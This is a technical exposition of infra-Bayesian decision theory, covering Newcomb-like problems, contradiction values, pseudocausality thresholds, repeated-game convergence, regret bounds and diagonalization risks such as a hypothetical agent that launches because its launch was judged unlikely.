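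If a contradiction is worth 1, Murphy still mispredicts, and the agent values each of the two good policies at about 0.01. The agent picks "one-box only if full", which earns $10 less on average than the best policy.

Exploration itself costs far more than that, about $10,000 per game, because the agent misses the million 1% of the time. Exploring less often reduces this loss but also makes exposure rarer. The method also assumes that the agent can distinguish what it intended from what it did, and that Omega can read the coin. The original problem makes neither assumption.

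### A chance that is smaller than any number

Omega could also make rare mistakes of its own. Suppose it errs at an unknown rate ε, where 0 < ε ≤ 0.01. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full then has some chance of seeing a full box even if Omega predicted two-boxing. If contradictions carry an infinite reward, that chance is enough to deter Murphy.

The agent's value jumps when ε reaches 0, even though a perfect predictor looks like the limit of such predictors as ε shrinks. The wrong prediction is worth infinity to the agent as long as ε is above 0, but $1,000 when ε is exactly 0, because the box is then certainly empty. Kosoy and Appel's sets have to include their limit points, so taking the limit lets Murphy choose the environment that the small errors had ruled out.

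The result depends on the order of the steps. The modeller can first work out, for each policy, which distributions contain no contradiction, and then take limits. For the agent that one-boxes only if the box is full, the remaining distributions all make a full box very likely, and in the limit the box is certainly full. This is the right answer for a perfect predictor, but the resulting belief function is not pseudocausal, so no set of ordinary environments produces it.

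Kosoy and Appel wanted to keep the set of environments, so they changed what counts as a limit. A surmeasure is a measure plus a label, "possible" or "impossible", for every history that ends in Nirvana. Any such history with positive probability must be labelled "possible". One with zero probability may also be labelled "possible", and Kosoy and Appel then write its probability as 0+. Murphy avoids every surmeasure under which Nirvana is possible, even if its probability is 0+.

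They also defined a distance between surmeasures that takes the labels into account. If some Nirvana history is possible under one surmeasure but not the other, their distance is at least γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1 and t is the length of the shortest such history. With γ = 0.9 and t = 2, the distance is at least 0.81. An Omega that errs at rate ε therefore stays at least this far from one that leaves the box empty and cannot be caught out, however small ε becomes. As ε approaches 0, the sequence converges instead to a surmeasure in which the box is empty with probability 1 and the agent finds a full box, then reaches Nirvana, with probability 0+.

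Completing a space means adding a limit for every sequence whose members get arbitrarily close to one another, as the real numbers fill the gaps between fractions. Kosoy and Appel's completion theorem shows that completing the measures of their theory under the new distance yields exactly the surmeasures. Labelling events 0+ is therefore equivalent to forbidding Murphy to take limits that lose a contradiction. Another theorem shows that any acausal hypothesis can be written as a set of environments with such labels, and that removing Nirvana from this set gives back the original hypothesis.

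This remedy does not change the game's payoffs, but it depends on the infinite reward. A 0+ chance of an infinite reward deters Murphy, but a 0+ chance of a reward of 1 would not, because it adds nothing to the agent's expected utility. The agent also could not learn from any amount of data which label is right, because an event with probability 0+ occurs no more often than an impossible one.

### Putting the policy into the state

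A modeller who doesn't insist on a set of environments can use the acausal belief function directly, with the policy recorded in the state alongside the destiny. The full-box version with a perfect Omega then has four states:

| Policy in the state | Destiny in the state | Utility ($1 million = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box always | full box, takes one, $1,000,000 | 1 |
| One-box only if empty | empty box, takes one, $0 | 0 |
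| One-box only if full | full box, takes one, $1,000,000 | 1 |
| Two-box always | empty box, takes both, $1,000 | 0.001 |

When the agent updates on its own policy at the start, the other three states become contradictions, each worth 1. Murphy picks the lowest of the four values, which is always the true value of the policy. The agent therefore needs neither exploration nor an infinite reward to choose one of the two policies that earn the million.

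The same calculation works for any belief function, since the update removes every prediction except the correct one. But it requires comparing whole policies, which the Nirvana trick was designed to avoid. In Appel's interpretation, the policy affects the world as a mathematical fact that things in the environment can observe. The agent must also specify its whole policy at the start, including what it would do if it saw a box that it will never see. Here it is hard to dismiss the critics' complaint that the modeller assumes the answer, because the update rules out false predictions that the agent's experience would never contradict.

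### When the policy can be left out again

Environments that respond only to actions are the ones that ordinary learning theory deals with, so it is useful to know when a modeller can delete the policy from the state without harm. Once it is gone, Omega can predict any policy π while the agent follows π′. The new value of π′ is

new value of π′ = min over π of [ value of following π′ when Omega predicts π ]

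where a contradiction counts as 1. This equals the original value if no wrong prediction is worse for the agent than the correct one. Appel's 2021 pseudocausality condition guarantees this for every utility function between 0 and 1, which is more than most problems can satisfy. Appel therefore looked for a weaker condition, and illustrated the difficulty with a story about the Egyptian god Anubis.

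An agent dies and comes before Anubis, who will either admit it to the afterlife or have the monster Ammit devour it. Anubis bases his judgement on what the agent would do in a situation that rarely arises in the afterlife. If he misjudges the agent, the agent can prove him wrong only by getting into that situation. The small chance of proving him wrong does little to make up for a much larger chance of being eaten.

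Suppose Anubis admits 90% of the agents he expects to behave well and 10% of those he expects to behave badly, and the situation arises for 1% of those admitted. Let the afterlife be worth 1 and being devoured 0. A good agent has a value of 0.9 if Anubis judges it correctly. If he expects it to behave badly, its value is 0.1, and it has a 0.001 chance of proving him wrong.

Appel gave two ways to make the misjudgement harmless. One is to limit its effect. If Anubis admitted 89.9% of the agents he expected to behave badly, a misjudged good agent would lose only 0.001 from the lower chance of admission, while its chance of a contradiction would be about 0.009. The other is to make the agent care less about ordinary outcomes relative to a contradiction. If the afterlife is worth s instead of 1, a correct judgement is worth 0.9s to a good agent and a misjudgement is worth 0.099s + 0.001, so the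 misjudgement is harmless if s is at most about 0.00125.

### The trade-off between exposure and harm

Appel's condition, x-pseudocausality, covers both solutions. It compares the chance of exposing a wrong prediction with the size of the change that the prediction makes, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

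Let x be a number above 0 and at most 1, and suppose that each H(π) is an ordinary set of probability distributions. The belief function H is x-pseudocausal if, for all policies π and π′ and every μ in H(π),

μ(destinies that π′ could not produce) ≥ x × min over ν in H(π′) of d(μ, ν)

where d is total variation distance. The left side is the probability that an agent following π′ exposes a prediction of π. On the right is the distance from what happens under the wrong prediction to the nearest thing that could happen under the correct one. A prediction with large effects must therefore carry a large risk of exposure, and x sets the exchange rate. At x = 1, the condition is the same as the 2021 version of pseudocausality.

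Appel proved that if H is x-pseudocausal and no outcome has a utility above x, deleting the policy from the state leaves the value of every policy unchanged. To see why, let d be the distance between the two distributions. The wrong prediction moves probability d away from the outcomes that would have followed a correct one. Those outcomes are worth at most x, so the agent loses at most xd. Contradictions have probability at least xd and are worth 1, so the agent gains at least as much as it loses.

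### Five thresholds

The largest x a problem allows is the smallest ratio of exposure to distance over all pairs of policies that lead to different results. For the noisy version of the full-box problem, the calculation uses the predictor from *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, which errs in only one direction. If it predicts that the agent will two-box on seeing a full box, it still fills the box with probability ε.

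| Problem | Omega predicts | The agent's policy | Chance of exposure | Distance | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | two-box | one-box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | refuse | pay | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Full-box version, error rate ε | two-box always | one-box only if full | ε | 1 | ε |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | pay | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Full-box version, perfect Omega | two-box always | one-box only if full | 0 | 1 | none above 0 |

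Each row shows a pair of policies with the lowest ratio. The distance is always 1 because the wrong prediction and the correct one never lead to the same destiny. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, a payer whom Omega predicts correctly either hands over $100 on heads or wins the prize on tails. If Omega predicts refusal instead, the possible destinies are keeping the $100 on heads and getting nothing on tails. The payer can expose the error only on heads, so the ratio is 0.5 to 1.

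In XOR blackmail, an agent that refuses to pay exposes a wrong prediction 99% of the time, but one that pays does so only 1% of the time. The condition has to hold for both agents, so the limit is the lower probability, 0.01.

If Omega errs at rate ε in both directions in the full-box problem, the two distributions overlap slightly. The distance between them falls to 1 − ε, and the largest x becomes ε/(1 − ε). For an error rate of 1%, the largest x is 0.0101 instead of 0.01.

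One utility function is enough to check every row. Give utility s to each destiny that could follow the correct prediction and 0 to all the others. The agent's policy is then worth s if Omega predicts correctly. Under the wrong prediction, everything except the contradiction is worth 0, so the policy is worth exactly the chance of exposure. The wrong prediction is harmless as long as s is no larger than that chance:

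- In Newcomb's problem, s can be as high as 1.
- In counterfactual mugging, s = 0.5 makes both predictions worth 0.5. At s = 0.6, the correct prediction is worth 0.6 and the wrong one still 0.5, so Murphy mispredicts.
- In the noisy full-box version, s can be no higher than ε.
- In XOR blackmail, s can be no higher than 0.01.
- With a perfect Omega in the full-box version, any s above 0 is too high.

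### How much a contradiction must be worth

Shrinking all ordinary utilities to the range from 0 to x has the same effect on the agent's choices as leaving them between 0 and 1 and raising the value of a contradiction to 1/x. The thresholds can therefore be restated as minimum values for a contradiction. To preserve every policy's value for every utility function between 0 and 1, a contradiction must be worth at least 1 in Newcomb's problem, 2 in counterfactual mugging and 100 in XOR blackmail. For a noisy Omega in the full-box version, it must be worth at least 1/ε, which is 100 at an error rate of 1% and a million at an error rate of one in a million. No value is high enough for a perfect Omega, because the agent has no chance of receiving it.

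A modeller could avoid calculating x by making contradictions extremely valuable in every problem. Appel noted that this would cover more decision problems but would also give the agent more reason to act against predictions of its behaviour. Kosoy later studied the extreme case by adding an ever larger constant to every loss, which makes contradictions relatively better because missing probability incurs no loss. In the limit, whenever a problem meets the 2025 pseudocausality condition, every policy the agent might choose is truly optimal, even in a single episode. But Kosoy thinks this limiting rule is incompatible with learning. The rule can lead to entirely different decisions for a probability of zero and a tiny positive probability, and an agent that estimates probabilities from experience cannot reliably tell the two apart.

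### Why a small x may not matter

The thresholds are stricter than an agent with one particular goal needs. Total variation distance measures how much a wrong prediction changes the probabilities of outcomes, but not whether the change is good or bad. In XOR blackmail, the pair that limits x to 0.01 is a payer whom the blackmailer mistakes for a refuser. This error gives the payer a 99% chance of the best outcome in the problem, no termites and no letter. It would harm only an agent that preferred paying the blackmailer to being left alone. For an agent that cares about money, a contradiction worth 1 already gives both policies their true values.

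Even when a wrong prediction lowers the value of the best policy, the agent may still choose it. In a problem with only two policies, the better one's value never falls below the other's. If the agent follows the better policy but Omega predicts the worse one, the agent gets what the worse policy would have got, except that some outcomes become contradictions, which are worth at least as much. The better policy's worst case is therefore at least the true value of the worse policy, and the worse policy's worst case cannot exceed that value. This is why the agent still pays in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads only 1% of the time.

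The order can change with more policies. The next table shows the full-box version with an error rate of 1%, where $1,001,000 has utility 1.

| Policy | True value | Worst case, contradiction worth 1 | Worst case, contradiction worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box always | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| One-box only if empty | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-box only if full | 0.999 | 0.01099 | 0.02099 |
| Two-box always | 0.01099 | 0.01099 | 0.01099 |

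When a contradiction is worth 1, the agent ranks always one-boxing below always two-boxing, though one-boxing is about ninety times better. Two policies also tie for its top rank, one that earns $1 million and one that earns about $11,000 on average. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* finds the same tie for a single episode.

Raising the value of a contradiction above 1 breaks the tie and makes the agent one-box on a full box. With a value of 2, the agent still values that policy at only 0.02099, and the contradiction would have to be worth nearly 100 for the agent to value the policy correctly. Repeating the game can also break the tie, even if a contradiction is worth only 1.

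## Facing the same problem many times

In a single game of the full-box problem, with an Omega that errs 1% of the time and a contradiction worth 1, the agent values the best policy at only 0.011, the same as always two-boxing. An agent that expects to play twice ranks the best policy first. If it expects a thousand games, it values that policy at 0.96, close to the true value of 0.999.

### Why Murphy runs out of wrong predictions

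In the 2025 version, a contradiction in any episode removes the agent's whole history from Murphy's consideration. If Omega mispredicts the agent a hundred times and the agent exposes the error only on the hundredth, the ninety-nine earlier episodes do the agent no harm, because the entire history counts as 1. Each new misprediction therefore risks undoing all the damage Murphy has done so far.

Reputation plays no part in this, because Omega's prediction in one episode does not depend on what the agent did in earlier ones.

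As before, Omega errs only by filling a box it should leave empty, with probability ε = 0.01. Suppose the agent follows "one-box only if full" in every episode. If Murphy has Omega predict that the agent will always two-box, the agent gets $1,000 in 99% of episodes and exposes the error in the other 1%.

It is easiest to count losses here, because a contradiction adds none. With $1,001,000 as utility 1, ending an episode with $1 million is a loss of α ≈ 0.001, and ending it with $1,000 is a loss of β ≈ 0.999. If Omega mispredicts in m of n episodes, the agent gets through all of them without a contradiction with probability (1 − ε)^m. Its average loss per episode is then (mβ + (n − m)α)/n, so

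value = 1 − (1 − ε)^m × (mβ + (n − m)α) / n

Murphy picks the m that makes this lowest.

| Episodes (n) | Murphy's choice of m | Worst case, one-box only if full | Worst case, two-box always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.097 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.634 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.963 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 89 | 0.996 | 0.011 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.011 |

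The value of always two-boxing stays the same as the number of episodes n grows, because Murphy does best by predicting that policy correctly every time. The agent ranks always one-boxing below always two-boxing in a single episode but above it at n = 2, where one-boxing has a worst-case value of 0.020.

At an error rate ε of 1%, Murphy never uses more than 99 mispredictions, however long the game. After m mispredictions, one more increases the damage by a fraction of about 1/m but cuts his chance of escaping exposure by 1%, so he stops at about 1/ε. Because the damage is averaged over all n episodes, the policy is undervalued by at most 1/(eεn), where e ≈ 2.718. Bringing this below 0.01 takes about 3,700 episodes at an error rate of 1%, but about 37 million at an error rate of one in a million. Beyond 98,901 episodes at the 1% rate, even one misprediction loses Murphy more than it gains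 him, so the policy's worst case equals its true value.

The improvement comes entirely from the rule that a contradiction cancels earlier losses. If a contradiction counted as 1 only for its own episode, the best policy's worst case would stay at 0.011 for every n.

Repetition also helps in counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads only 1% of the time. Over 1,000 episodes, the worst case of paying rises from 0.02 to 0.96.

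If Omega is perfect in the full-box problem, ε is 0, so (1 − ε)^m is 1 for every m. Murphy can then mispredict in every episode at no risk. The agent therefore expects an empty box each time, and repetition never breaks the tie.

### The convergence theorem

A theorem in the 2025 version extends this pattern to every problem that meets its pseudocausality condition. The agent faces the problem infinitely many times and discounts later episodes by a factor γ below 1. Episode k, counting from 0, has weight (1 − γ)γ^k, and the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.999, about 63% of the weight falls on the first thousand episodes.

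The theorem has two parts, both about what happens as γ approaches 1. First, the best worst-case value under the hypothesis approaches the value of the best policy in the real problem. Second, if the worst-case value of an agent's policies under the hypothesis approaches the best possible, their results in the real problem also approach the best possible.

Let π* be the optimal single-episode policy that the pseudocausality condition refers to, and let V be its true value. The argument then has six steps:

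1. Murphy can always let Omega predict correctly. A policy's worst case is therefore never above its true value, and no policy has a worst case above V.
2. Let the agent follow π* in every episode. Call a prediction harmful if it leaves the agent with less than V in that episode, counting a contradiction as 1. Every harmful prediction carries some chance of exposure. If a prediction carried none, π* could produce every destiny that is possible under the predicted policy. By pseudocausality the predicted policy would then be optimal too, so the agent would still get V.
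3. An episode has finitely many steps, actions and observations, so Omega has finitely many policies to predict. Let s be the highest probability with which a harmful prediction escapes exposure. Since there are finitely many predictions and each has a chance of exposure, s is below 1.
4. Choose any number M. The first M harmful predictions do the most damage if they come at the very start, where the weights are highest, and even then they cost the agent at most 1 − γ^M. Murphy can make further harmful predictions only if the first M escape exposure, which has probability at most s^M, so the further ones cost at most s^M. In all other episodes the agent gets at least V. Therefore

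   worst case of π* ≥ V − (1 − γ^M) − s^M

5. Make M large enough that s^M is negligible, then hold M fixed and let γ approach 1. The term 1 − γ^M vanishes, so the worst case of π* approaches V. This proves the first claim.
6. A policy that is nearly the best under the hypothesis must now have a worst case close to V. Its true value is at least as high as its worst case and cannot exceed V, which proves the second claim.

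The theorem gives no rate of convergence. The inequality in step 4 gives one for any particular problem, but that rate depends on s. In the noisy full-box problem s is 0.99, and with γ = 0.99999 and M = 700 the inequality puts the worst case of π* within 0.008 of V. The pseudocausality condition requires only that s be below 1, so another problem that satisfies it may need a γ much closer to 1 to get as close to V.

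The theorem also guarantees nothing about a single encounter, as the tie in the noisy full-box problem shows. The same is largely true for an agent that cares little about later episodes, even if it will play many times.

### Having the right hypothesis and learning it

The theorem also assumes that the agent already holds the hypothesis that describes its problem. When Kosoy and Appel went through the standard decision problems in 2020, they warned that their analysis was "cheating, in a sense" for this reason. They were much more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior would learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

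To make the question precise, they defined regret relative to a hypothesis. Let V_H(π) be the worst-case value of policy π under hypothesis H. Then

regret of π under H = max over π′ of V_H(π′) − V_H(π)

Regret here is relative to an agent that knows H from the start but still has to plan for Murphy. In a single noisy full-box game, always two-boxing has a regret of 0 because it ties for the highest worst case. Over 1,000 episodes, its regret is at least 0.95.

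A set of hypotheses is learnable if we can choose a policy for each γ so that the regret approaches 0 under every hypothesis in the set as γ approaches 1. The agent has to use the same policy whichever hypothesis is true, so it needs time to find out which one it faces. That time doesn't help if an early mistake has already done permanent damage. Suppose that under one hypothesis, going left on the first step yields 1 forever and going right yields 0 forever, and under the other the results are swapped. Either first step then yields 0 forever under one of the two hypotheses, so the set is not learnable.

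Kosoy and Appel proved that an agent will learn any learnable set of hypotheses if its prior gives every hypothesis in the set some weight and it maximises the prior-weighted worst case. Such an agent has the lowest possible average regret under its prior, so its average must approach 0 if any other agent's does. A hypothesis with weight w contributes w times its own regret to this average, so its regret is at most the average divided by w. If the average is 0.001, a hypothesis with weight 0.01 has a regret of at most 0.1. The agent may therefore take a long time to learn a hypothesis it considers unlikely.

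Together with the convergence theorem, this gives a way to learn Newcomb-like problems. Suppose the hypothesis for a pseudocausal problem belongs to a learnable set and has positive weight in the prior. As γ approaches 1, the agent's regret under that hypothesis vanishes, and its results in the real problem approach the best possible. This still requires a proof that the set is learnable and a prior that includes a suitable hypothesis.

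Kosoy has sketched a way to construct such a prior. It starts with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but takes too much computation to use, then replaces each hypothesis with a tractable set of distributions that contains it. The resulting list need not include a full description of the true world, as long as one of the sets correctly describes some useful part of it.

Low regret guarantees less when pseudocausality fails. In the full-box problem with a perfect Omega, an agent can have zero regret under the hypothesis built from one copy per prediction and still take both boxes whenever it sees a full box, so learning that hypothesis perfectly would not ensure that it gets the million.

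### Learners that put a value on each action

If the standard learners that Bell and colleagues studied keep trying every action, they can settle only on a ratifiable policy, such as two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The condition is weaker for a learner that stops exploring: the actions it still takes need only be equally good given its policy. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner that stops exploring early may therefore end up one-boxing, but only because it no longer checks whether two-boxing pays more.

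These algorithms do better on some other problems with predictors. In one version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets 10 if it avoids Death, 5 if it meets him in Aleppo and 0 if it meets him in Damascus. Death responds to the probabilities with which the agent chooses between the cities. The only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and this is also the best policy. Bell and colleagues simulated a softmax learner, which favours actions with higher estimated values but keeps some randomness. They did at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 steps at each of many settings. The learner reliably found the best policy if its randomness declined slowly enough.

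An ε-greedy learner takes the action that looks best, but explores at random a small share of the time. It can never settle on a policy in the original Death in Damascus, where meeting Death is worth 0 in either city, because the only ratifiable policy there is to choose each city half the time. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem and proved that even a slow-cooling softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy in it.

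These failures come from valuing actions separately, as Bell and colleagues' account of earlier work shows. Several researchers had studied learners that assign values directly to policies and found that they converge on the best policy they consider. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner would try always one-boxing and always two-boxing, find that one-boxing earns twice as much, and settle on it, without needing sets of distributions or Murphy. Because an agent can learn to one-box without infra-Bayesianism, the case for infra-Bayesian learning has to rest on environments that the agent can describe only in part.

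### Regret bounds for partly described environments

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study learning in environments of this kind. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action and receives an observation, which together determine its reward. A model assigns to every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent knows a class of models but not which of them are true. Its regret under a true model is T times the model's best worst-case reward, minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable environment that fits the model.

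In this framework, an "action" can be a complete policy for one episode, and the observation is then everything that happens in that episode. A model can then specify directly how Omega responds to each policy. The full-box problem with a perfect Omega becomes a choice among four options, two of which pay $1 million. The model needs no contradictions, and the failure of pseudocausality does no harm, because the agent sees what each policy earns and never has to expose a wrong prediction.

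The drawback of this convenience is that the agent has to learn about policies as wholes, and their number doubles with every additional observation to which it could respond in two ways. With 20 such observations there are more than a million policies. The approach also requires Omega to respond to the policy the agent has picked for the current episode. If Omega instead responds to the probabilities with which the agent picks among policies, the agent has to treat those probabilities as part of its action.

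The framework also adds up rewards round by round, so a contradiction cannot cancel losses from earlier rounds. Its bounds therefore do not carry over directly to the repeated games in the table above, where the results depend entirely on that cancellation.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm alternates between estimating the environment and choosing an action. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities set so that if the agent would do badly under some model, the next observations are likely to distinguish that model from the current estimate. It makes the estimate using a procedure that imitates a prediction market. Because each model is a set of probability distributions, the measure of how much two models differ has to be asymmetric. A model that allows many distributions can produce the same observations as one that allows only a few of them, but the reverse is not true.

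For two kinds of problem, the total regret over T rounds provably grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards 0. The first is the robust linear bandit, a choice among options whose possible results satisfy unknown linear constraints, and the second is robust episodic reinforcement learning. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

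Regret is measured against the worst-case value because the usual standard, the best policy in hindsight, is too demanding. In some robust problems, the agent's regret against that policy would grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

An agent that plans for the worst case can still earn more than the worst-case amount. Several models may be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose the agent's class of models includes a vague one, on which Omega may do anything, and a specific one, on which a policy of one-boxing on a full box brings $1 million. If Omega behaves as the specific model describes, both models are true. The vague model guarantees at most $1,000 per episode, but an agent that learns the whole class will still come to earn about $1 million per episode.

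### What a learner can compute

A regret bound shows that enough data is available, but not that an agent could process it in a reasonable time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one with similar regret exists.

Aryal and colleagues built a working agent that runs on an ordinary computer because it handles only problems with no changing states, a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses. They also report that their regret bounds are still linear in the number of rounds, so the bounds don't guarantee that the average regret ever shrinks.

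In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a class of problems that an agent can learn both quickly and with little computation. One reason they give for wanting such results is that an opponent may be able to predict the learner's actions. In their setting, each option is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another. The balls may have any number of dimensions, and a one-dimensional ball is an interval. The reward is a linear function of the option and the outcome. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy for a given option, and an adversary may choose any distribution whose average satisfies them. A technical condition excludes equations whose solutions only touch the edge of the outcome ball.

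A simplified version of their algorithm shows how the agent learns. The agent keeps a region, small at first, of the combinations of options and average outcomes it believes possible. It picks the option with the best worst case within this region and plays it for a block of n rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the region, the agent enlarges the region to include it. Since every enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, the agent needs only about log n of them. It never learns constraints that the adversary gives it no chance to observe, but those do not affect its reward. With blocks of about T^(2/3) rounds, the regret grows roughly as T^(2/3). The full algorithm reduces this to about √T, which no learner can improve on except by logarithmic factors, and the computing time grows only polynomially with T and the size of the problem description.

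One of the Newcomb games fits this class exactly. In this game, the agent one-boxes with probability p and Omega fills the opaque box with the same probability, so the average reward is (1 + p)/3, which is linear in p. If the agent treats p as its option and the reward as the outcome, both lie in intervals, and the game is one of the hypotheses Kosoy and Pathak allow. Their learner would therefore learn to choose p near 1, even though it doesn't initially know how Omega responds.

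The full-box problem does not fit as neatly if Omega fills the box with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. The agent's action then matters only when Omega has filled the box, so the average reward contains a p² term. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of their class are NP-hard, so efficient learners for them are unlikely to exist.

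## Acting against predictions of one's own action

Murphy avoids mispredicting an infra-Bayesian agent because contradicting a prediction counts as the best possible outcome for the agent. The agent therefore gains by proving a prediction wrong, and a badly built hypothesis can lead it to take an action merely because the hypothesis makes that action unlikely. Researchers call this diagonalization, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a number that differs from every number on a list.

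The problem can arise when a hypothesis covers the agent's own actions as well as the world's response to them. To evaluate an action, the agent updates on taking it and counts everything the update rules out as 1. Suppose a distribution gives the action probability p, and the action leads to an average utility of u. The action's value under that distribution is then

pu + (1 − p)

If p is 0.01, the action has a value of at least 0.99, however bad its consequences. Murphy picks the distribution with the lowest value, so this inflated value matters only if every distribution in the set makes the action unlikely. If the agent probably takes the action in even one distribution, the consequences count again.

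### The cosmic ray problem

In 2021 Appel analyzed this effect in a problem that EDT handles poorly. An agent can take a left path worth 0.4 or a right path worth 0.5. In rare cases a cosmic ray hits the agent, reverses its choice and corrupts its later decisions, which gives a utility of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, so if it went right, a ray would almost certainly be the reason. An EDT agent therefore values the right path at about 0 and goes left, which confirms its prediction.

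The story doesn't specify how the rays depend on the agent's choice, and Appel encoded it in three ways. Below, L and R mean the agent goes left or right with no ray, and L* and R* mean it goes left or right because of a ray.

| Distributions in the hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 L + 0.001 R* | 0.4006 | 0.999 | right |
| certainly L; certainly R* | 0.4 | 0 | left |
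| 0.999 L + 0.001 R*; 0.999 R + 0.001 L* | 0.4006 | 0.5005 | right |

The single distribution in the first row predicts that the agent goes left unless a ray intervenes. Left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006, and right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999. The agent therefore goes right and escapes EDT's self-fulfilling belief, but only because going right contradicts the prediction. The right path's utility of 0.5 never enters the calculation, because the distribution contains no case in which the agent goes right unharmed. The agent would still go right if that path were worth 0.1.

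The second row describes a world in which the agent is free to choose, but going right causes the ray. Going left is worth 0.4 under the first distribution and 1 under the second, because of the contradiction. Going right is worth 1 and 0 respectively. The agent goes left, which is correct if going right really does cause the rays.

In the third row, the agent can choose its intention, and a ray reverses either intention 0.1% of the time. Going left is worth 0.4006 and 0.999 under the two distributions, and going right is worth 0.999 and 0.5005. The agent goes right, as it should when rays are equally rare on both paths. The true averages are 0.3996 for intending left and 0.4995 for intending right. The agent overestimates both by 0.001 because it counts a reversed choice as a contradiction, but since the errors are equal, they don't affect its decision.

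### Leaving the agent's own action open

A single distribution causes trouble even without rays. Let both paths be safe, and let q be the probability that the agent goes right. Then

value of left = 0.4(1 − q) + q = 0.4 + 0.6q

value of right = 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q

Right has the higher value only if q is below about 0.545. An agent that is correctly 99% sure it will take the better path values left at 0.994 and right at 0.505, so it goes left, which is the worse choice.

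Appel concluded that a hypothesis should leave the agent's own action wholly uncertain. For every action, the hypothesis should contain a distribution in which the agent takes that action, and the agent should assign no probabilities to these distributions. If the hypothesis here contains one distribution in which the agent certainly goes left and another in which it certainly goes right, the worst cases are 0.4 and 0.5, which are the true values.

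The rule can also be stated exactly. If we update a hypothesis about the whole world on each policy, then combine the results with total uncertainty about the policy, a hypothesis that satisfies the rule comes back unchanged. With left and right as the policies, the second encoding of the cosmic ray problem passes this test, the first fails badly, and the third fails slightly, which is why the third's values are 0.001 too high. A modeller can correct those values by having the agent update on its intention instead of the path it ends up taking.

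The rule matters more when a hypothesis records whole policies, because there are so many of them. If a single distribution spreads its probability evenly over a million policies, every policy is worth at least 0.999999, and a policy's results barely affect its value. The effect is weaker if the hypothesis records only destinies, because many policies can produce the same destiny without contradicting it.

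Appel argues that an agent can reasonably treat its own choice as something it can't assign a probability to, because it can look at what its beliefs predict and then do further computation before it acts. Relative to those beliefs, the agent is an opponent with more computing power and an incentive to prove them wrong, which is the kind of opponent Knightian uncertainty is meant for.

### Doing something terrible because it was unlikely

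Appel worried that such an agent might launch nuclear weapons because it was confident that it would not. Suppose the agent's only distribution gives a 99.9% chance that it refrains, with utility 0.9, and a 0.1% chance that it launches, with utility 0. If outcomes that contradict the agent's actual choice count as utility 1, launching has an expected utility of 0.999 and refraining 0.9001, so the agent launches.

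Appel replies that the agent doesn't have to assign a single probability to its own action. If it also considers a distribution in which it certainly launches, the worst case of launching falls to 0 while the worst case of refraining stays at 0.9001, so the agent now refrains.

A distribution that makes the action less than certain can also restrain the agent, but only slightly. In one of Appel's examples, the agent is certain to follow a policy under one distribution and gets 0.8. Under another, it follows the policy with probability 0.3 and gets only 0.1 if it does. The policy's value under the second distribution is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.73. Murphy picks this distribution, but the possibility of a very bad result has lowered the policy's value by only 0.07.

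The reply shows a modeller how to write one hypothesis. A learning agent has a prior over many, and some of them may predict its behaviour with confidence. Let w be the weight of a hypothesis in which the agent certainly refrains, and let the remaining weight go to one that leaves the choice open. Refraining is worth 0.9 under both. Launching is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so its overall value is

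w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

The agent launches only if w is above 0.9. At a weight of 0.1, the chance to contradict the first hypothesis adds 0.1 to the value of launching. So the prior keeps the agent from launching as long as hypotheses that describe the consequences of launching have enough weight.

If the other hypotheses don't make the unlikely action look bad, the agent may well take it. Appel regards this as healthy, because the agent then discredits a hypothesis that wrongly denied it a choice. The agent loses little by learning this way when the action is harmless, but if the action is a launch, the correction comes too late, so safety depends on the weights the agent gave its hypotheses beforehand.

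The effect grows with the value of a contradiction. If a contradiction is worth V, launching is worth wV, and the agent launches once the weight w exceeds 0.9/V. At the value of 100 calculated for XOR blackmail, the agent launches if w is above 0.009. If the reward for a contradiction is infinite, any positive weight is enough.

The third encoding of the cosmic ray problem also fails if contradictions earn an infinite reward. Neither distribution makes either path certain, so both paths have some chance of a contradiction under both distributions. Both paths are then infinitely good, and the agent has no reason to prefer one, even though the reversal rate is only one in a thousand. Kosoy and Appel's 2020 models of predictors avoid this because they contain a copy of the problem for every policy, so at least one copy is consistent with whatever the agent does.

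### Five-and-ten, and playing chicken

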